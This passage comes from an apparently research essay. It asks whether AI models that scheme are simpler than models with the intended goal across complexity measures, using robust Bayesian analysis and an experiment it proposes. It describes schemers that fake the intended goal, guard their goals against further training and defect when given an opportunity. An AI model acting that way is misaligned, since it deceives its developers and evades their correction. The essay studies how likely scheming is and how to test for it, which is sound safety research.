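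The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, a different learning rate, and extra penalties meant to prevent overfitting.

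## What would an argument have to show to hold on every plausible measure?

To claim that one goal is simpler than another on every plausible measure, we first have to name the measures. Call the set of admissible measures M. The claim that goal A is simpler than goal B is measure-robust, relative to M, if

C_m(A) < C_m(B) for every measure m in M

Let C_m(A) be the complexity, on measure m, of the simplest model that performs well because it has goal A. Goal A is simpler than goal B on that measure if C_m(A) is less than C_m(B). If neither goal is simpler on every measure in M, the set of plausible measures, then M does not rank them.

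Here is an example with three goals, three measures and invented figures, which leave out whatever the three models have in common.

| Goal | Description length (bits) | Computation (steps per run) | Parameters used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 60 | 10 | 900 |
| Reward | 30 | 20 | 700 |
| Scheming goal | 45 | 35 | 800 |

The reward-seeker is simpler than the schemer on all three measures, so that ranking doesn't depend on which one we choose. The schemer is simpler than the intended-goal model on two measures and more complex on the third, so that pair is unranked. A majority vote among the measures wouldn't help, because anyone could change the result by adding a near-copy of a measure they liked.

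The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a way to tell a tie from an unranked pair. A slight improvement to one option breaks a tie, but it may not settle a comparison between options that have no ranking. If we shorten the intended goal from 60 bits to 59, the schemer still has a shorter description and still takes longer to run, so the two remain unranked.

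Adding a measure to M can only shrink the set of rankings that hold on every measure in M, so we learn little from a claim of robustness until we know which measures M contains.

### Reporting a range

Statisticians have a similar problem when they can't agree on a prior. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read's *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (2021) reviews one approach, which replaces the single prior with a set of priors. The analyst updates each prior on the data and reports the lowest and highest resulting probabilities for a hypothesis. If the lowest is 30 per cent, the hypothesis has a probability of at least 30 per cent under every prior in the set.

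Each complexity measure gives a prior once we add a selection rule. Suppose the three measures above give odds of 8 to 1, 1 to 4 and 2 to 1 in favour of the schemer over the intended-goal model. If these two models are the only candidates, the schemer's probability is 89, 20 or 67 per cent, and we should report a range of 20 to 89 per cent. More training data won't narrow the range if both models predict the data equally well. Giacomini and colleagues study economic models with the same problem, where the data never change one part of the prior. They recommend reporting the range alongside the usual answer from a single prior.

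Evidence that separates the two models does help. Suppose the training record is 100 times less probable if the model is a schemer, perhaps because a schemer would probably have fallen for one of the developers' traps. The probability that the model is a schemer then falls to between 0.2 and 7 per cent, depending on the measure. The three measures still disagree about which model is simpler, but the intended-goal model is now more probable than the schemer on all of them. A conclusion about probability can therefore hold on every measure even when the ranking by simplicity doesn't.

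### Who decides which measures count?

Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes a class of reasonable priors, where each prior has to be sensible on its own, from a reasonable class of priors, where only the class as a whole has to be sensible. For learned goals the first standard is better, because each measure in M is a guess about what training favours.

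A natural test of a measure's plausibility is whether it predicts how networks generalise. Both sides can apply this test before discussing scheming. It rules out measuring a goal's complexity by the number of letters in its English name. It also rules out treating all input-output functions as equally complex, because we would then expect networks to overfit.

Dziugaite and colleagues argue that we should judge a theory of generalisation by its worst performance, because an average can hide complete failures. None of their 24 measures beat a coin flip by this standard on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. If we included only measures that did, M might be empty. Every claim would then hold on "every measure in M", including claims that contradict each other.

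Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope. They compare pairs of networks trained under different conditions, such as different depths. When we compare goals, we keep the conditions fixed and ask which of two solutions with the same training score the network will reach. A measure that fails when the depth changes might still answer this question well, so the test should compare such solutions under fixed conditions.

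Norms need particular care, because a norm that changes greatly for reasons unrelated to what the network learned is a poor guide to what training prefers. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained an image network on pictures of clothing and calculated its path norm, which combines the weights along each route through the network. With one version of gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell as they added training images. With another version, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down, although the network's accuracy barely changed.

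Another measure, the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, did better in their tests and correctly ordered three sets of images by difficulty. But it doesn't depend on the training method, so it can't reflect how training shapes the features a network learns. It also gives one number for a whole training set, so it can't rank a schemer against an intended-goal model that fits the same data.

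The list of candidate measures is also still growing. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) proposes one based on how similar a model's internal features are for different inputs, and proves that it generalises several older measures, including the degree of a polynomial and the number of splits in a decision tree. Nobody has yet used it to rank goals. Hubinger says training certainly has biases other than simplicity and speed, but researchers don't understand them well.

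### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

If M is too wide, no conclusion is robust. Pericchi notes that the set of all priors usually gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. A set containing every universal language has a similar problem, because for any goal, one of those languages makes it the simplest. Evidence doesn't help, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls belief inertia. Evidence of 100 to 1 against the schemer outweighs prior odds of 8 to 1 in its favour. But if the prior odds were a billion to 1, the same evidence would still leave the schemer favoured by ten million to 1, and the set of all priors includes even more extreme odds.

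A few conclusions hold on every prior, and Pericchi finds such conclusions compelling. For example, when training data rule out a rival goal, the probability of a goal that fits the data never falls.

If M is too narrow, the choice of measures already settles the conclusion. If M contains only the description length of the goal, schemers count as simpler whenever the intended goal is complicated, but if it contains only the amount of computation, they count as more complex. This problem is harder to notice when M contains several versions of one measure, such as the file sizes from three compression programs.

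Different complexity measures can lead to different choices even when applied to the same small object. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) compares tree depth, compressed size and an entropy measure on one class of decision trees. All three led to the same tree when there was no penalty for complexity, but to different trees once a penalty was added.

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) describes a related tension in statistics between robustness and learning. Strongly constraining how probable the models make the data gives robust answers but leaves nothing to learn, while relaxing that constraint makes learning possible but makes the answers brittle.

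A practical compromise is to start from one prior and allow for a limited amount of error in it. Giacomini and colleagues describe a standard way to do this:

prior = (1 − ε) × preferred prior + ε × any other prior

Suppose the preferred prior gives the schemer a probability of 20 per cent and ε is 0.1. The schemer's probability is then between 18 and 28 per cent. The upper bound rises with ε and reaches one half when ε is 0.375. Someone who thinks schemers are unlikely could report 0.375 as the amount of doubt about the measure that the conclusion can withstand.

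### What else does the argument need?

Even if every measure in M agrees on which goal is simpler, the argument has to compare the complexity of the whole models. A schemer with a shorter goal may need an extra rule for when to act as if it had the intended goal. The intended-goal model may need extra parts too, such as a way to find out what its developers want.

The gap also has to be larger than the combined length of the interpreters between the languages in M. Otherwise, the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee the ranking, and we would have to work out both descriptions in every language.

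Third, the argument needs a rule for how complexity affects what training selects, because a 50-bit difference can mean odds of 10^15 to 1 or almost nothing, depending on the rule. It must also specify whether the rule applies to single models or to whole classes. Carlsmith suspects that when some people call schemers' goals simple, they mean that training needs little work to land somewhere among them. In the same sense, spreading the molecules of a gas evenly through a box takes less work than gathering them in one corner. But that claim about schemers' goals is about how many there are, or how near they are to where training starts, and it doesn't show that any particular schemer is simple.

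The argument must also show that the rivals perform equally well in training. Otherwise a small difference in performance, added up over the whole training set, could outweigh the difference in complexity.

Finally, the argument should predict goals that training could plausibly produce. Carlsmith's "maximize hydrogen" objection is aimed at arguments that don't, since a model trained to collect gold coins seems unlikely to end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. Such a result would also fit poorly with the comparison between training and evolution, because human goals are connected to reproduction in ways we can understand. But Carlsmith adds that evolution's results may depend heavily on the path it takes.

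An example shows why the objection is hard to avoid. Suppose wanting hydrogen takes 20 bits fewer than wanting gold coins, which takes 30 bits fewer than the intended goal. Under the simplicity prior, a schemer that wants gold coins is about a billion times more probable than the intended-goal model, but a schemer that wants hydrogen is about a million times more probable than that. If each bit counted only a twentieth as much, hydrogen would be twice as probable as gold coins, which is easier to believe. But the gold-coin schemer would then be less than three times as probable as the intended-goal model, so simplicity would no longer be a strong reason to expect schemers.

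Giving shorter descriptions to goals related to training would avoid the hydrogen prediction, but it would help the intended goal too.

Strong selection for simplicity also conflicts with what Carlsmith calls the goal-guarding hypothesis, that a model can protect its goal from further training by scheming. Training would keep simplifying the goal, which gives the model less reason to scheme. A schemer that already has the simplest goal avoids this problem, but this again requires predicting that models learn a goal as simple as one about hydrogen.

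### Applying the list to both sides

| Requirement | Hubinger's case for expecting schemers | Belrose and Pope's case against |
|---|---|---|
| Every measure agrees | no, because schemers need more computation | not shown for description length |
| Whole models compared | only if everything except the goal costs the same | no, they discuss only the schemer's costs |
| Large enough gap | no estimate | no estimate |
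| Selection rule | training converges on simple, fast algorithms | none stated |
| Equal performance | assumed | not discussed |
| Plausible goals | doubtful, if the path of training doesn't matter | yes, goals resembling those in the training data |

Hubinger in effect answers the first requirement by arguing that speed is not an admissible measure, because the fastest models generalise badly. At most, this rules out an extreme preference for speed. A measure that adds a small penalty for computation to description length could be admissible and still favour the intended goal. Hubinger would have to show that training penalises computation too weakly to favour that goal, and the double-descent curve doesn't measure the penalty.

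Belrose and Pope start from biases that researchers have observed in real networks, so their measures are better candidates for M. But an equally capable model with the intended goal also needs chains of if-then reasoning and sometimes has to change its behaviour sharply, so we need to know how much more of both a schemer would need. They also point out that the brain's language cortex doesn't pretend to model language in pursuit of a hidden objective. This is weak evidence about capable agents, because the language cortex doesn't make long-term plans by itself.

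If there were only two candidates and simplicity alone had to support the estimate of 0.1 per cent or less, the schemer would have to be about 10 bits more complex than the other under the simplicity prior.

### An experiment that could meet the list

Researchers could begin with one pretrained model and train some copies to have the intended goal and others to scheme. They could adapt the method Goldstein's team used to train networks that fail on new examples, which adds a term to the loss. Here that term would control what a model does when it has an opportunity to defect.

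This method alone might produce a model that has just memorised when to misbehave. To check for real scheming, the researchers could convince a model that good performance no longer protects its goal. A schemer should then stop trying to perform well, while a model with the intended goal should keep trying. The researchers would keep only pairs of models whose total training losses differ by much less than the gap in complexity they want to study.

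Anyone making such an argument would also have to choose the set of measures M before looking at any schemers. They could do this by taking harmless pairs of solutions with equal loss, such as a colour rule and a shape rule, and testing which measures predict the one that training tends to produce. Following Dziugaite and colleagues, they would change one condition at a time and look at each measure's worst result as well as its average. They could then apply the measures that pass to the whole schemer and the whole intended-goal model.

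The next step is to find out what training does without the extra term. The researchers could continue training the pairs, as Soligo and colleagues did with narrow and general bad advice. They could also train many fresh copies from the start. If none of 1,000 fresh copies became a schemer, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.3 per cent. That many runs would be enough to detect a gap of 8 bits under the simplicity prior, but no feasible number could confirm odds of 10^15 to 1. If schemers appeared, their goals would show whether training produces anything like a desire for hydrogen.

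Hubinger warns that training a model not to defect may only make it more careful about when it defects, so good behaviour wouldn't prove that the model was no longer a schemer. The researchers would therefore have to repeat the test with changed incentives after training, and examine the models' internals where they could.

The most informative experiment would separately vary how complicated the intended goal is and how heavily training penalises written reasoning. Schemers should become more common as the intended goal gets more complicated if description length matters, and rarer as the penalty rises if computation matters. By comparing the two effects, researchers could estimate how many bits of description have the same effect in training as one step of computation.
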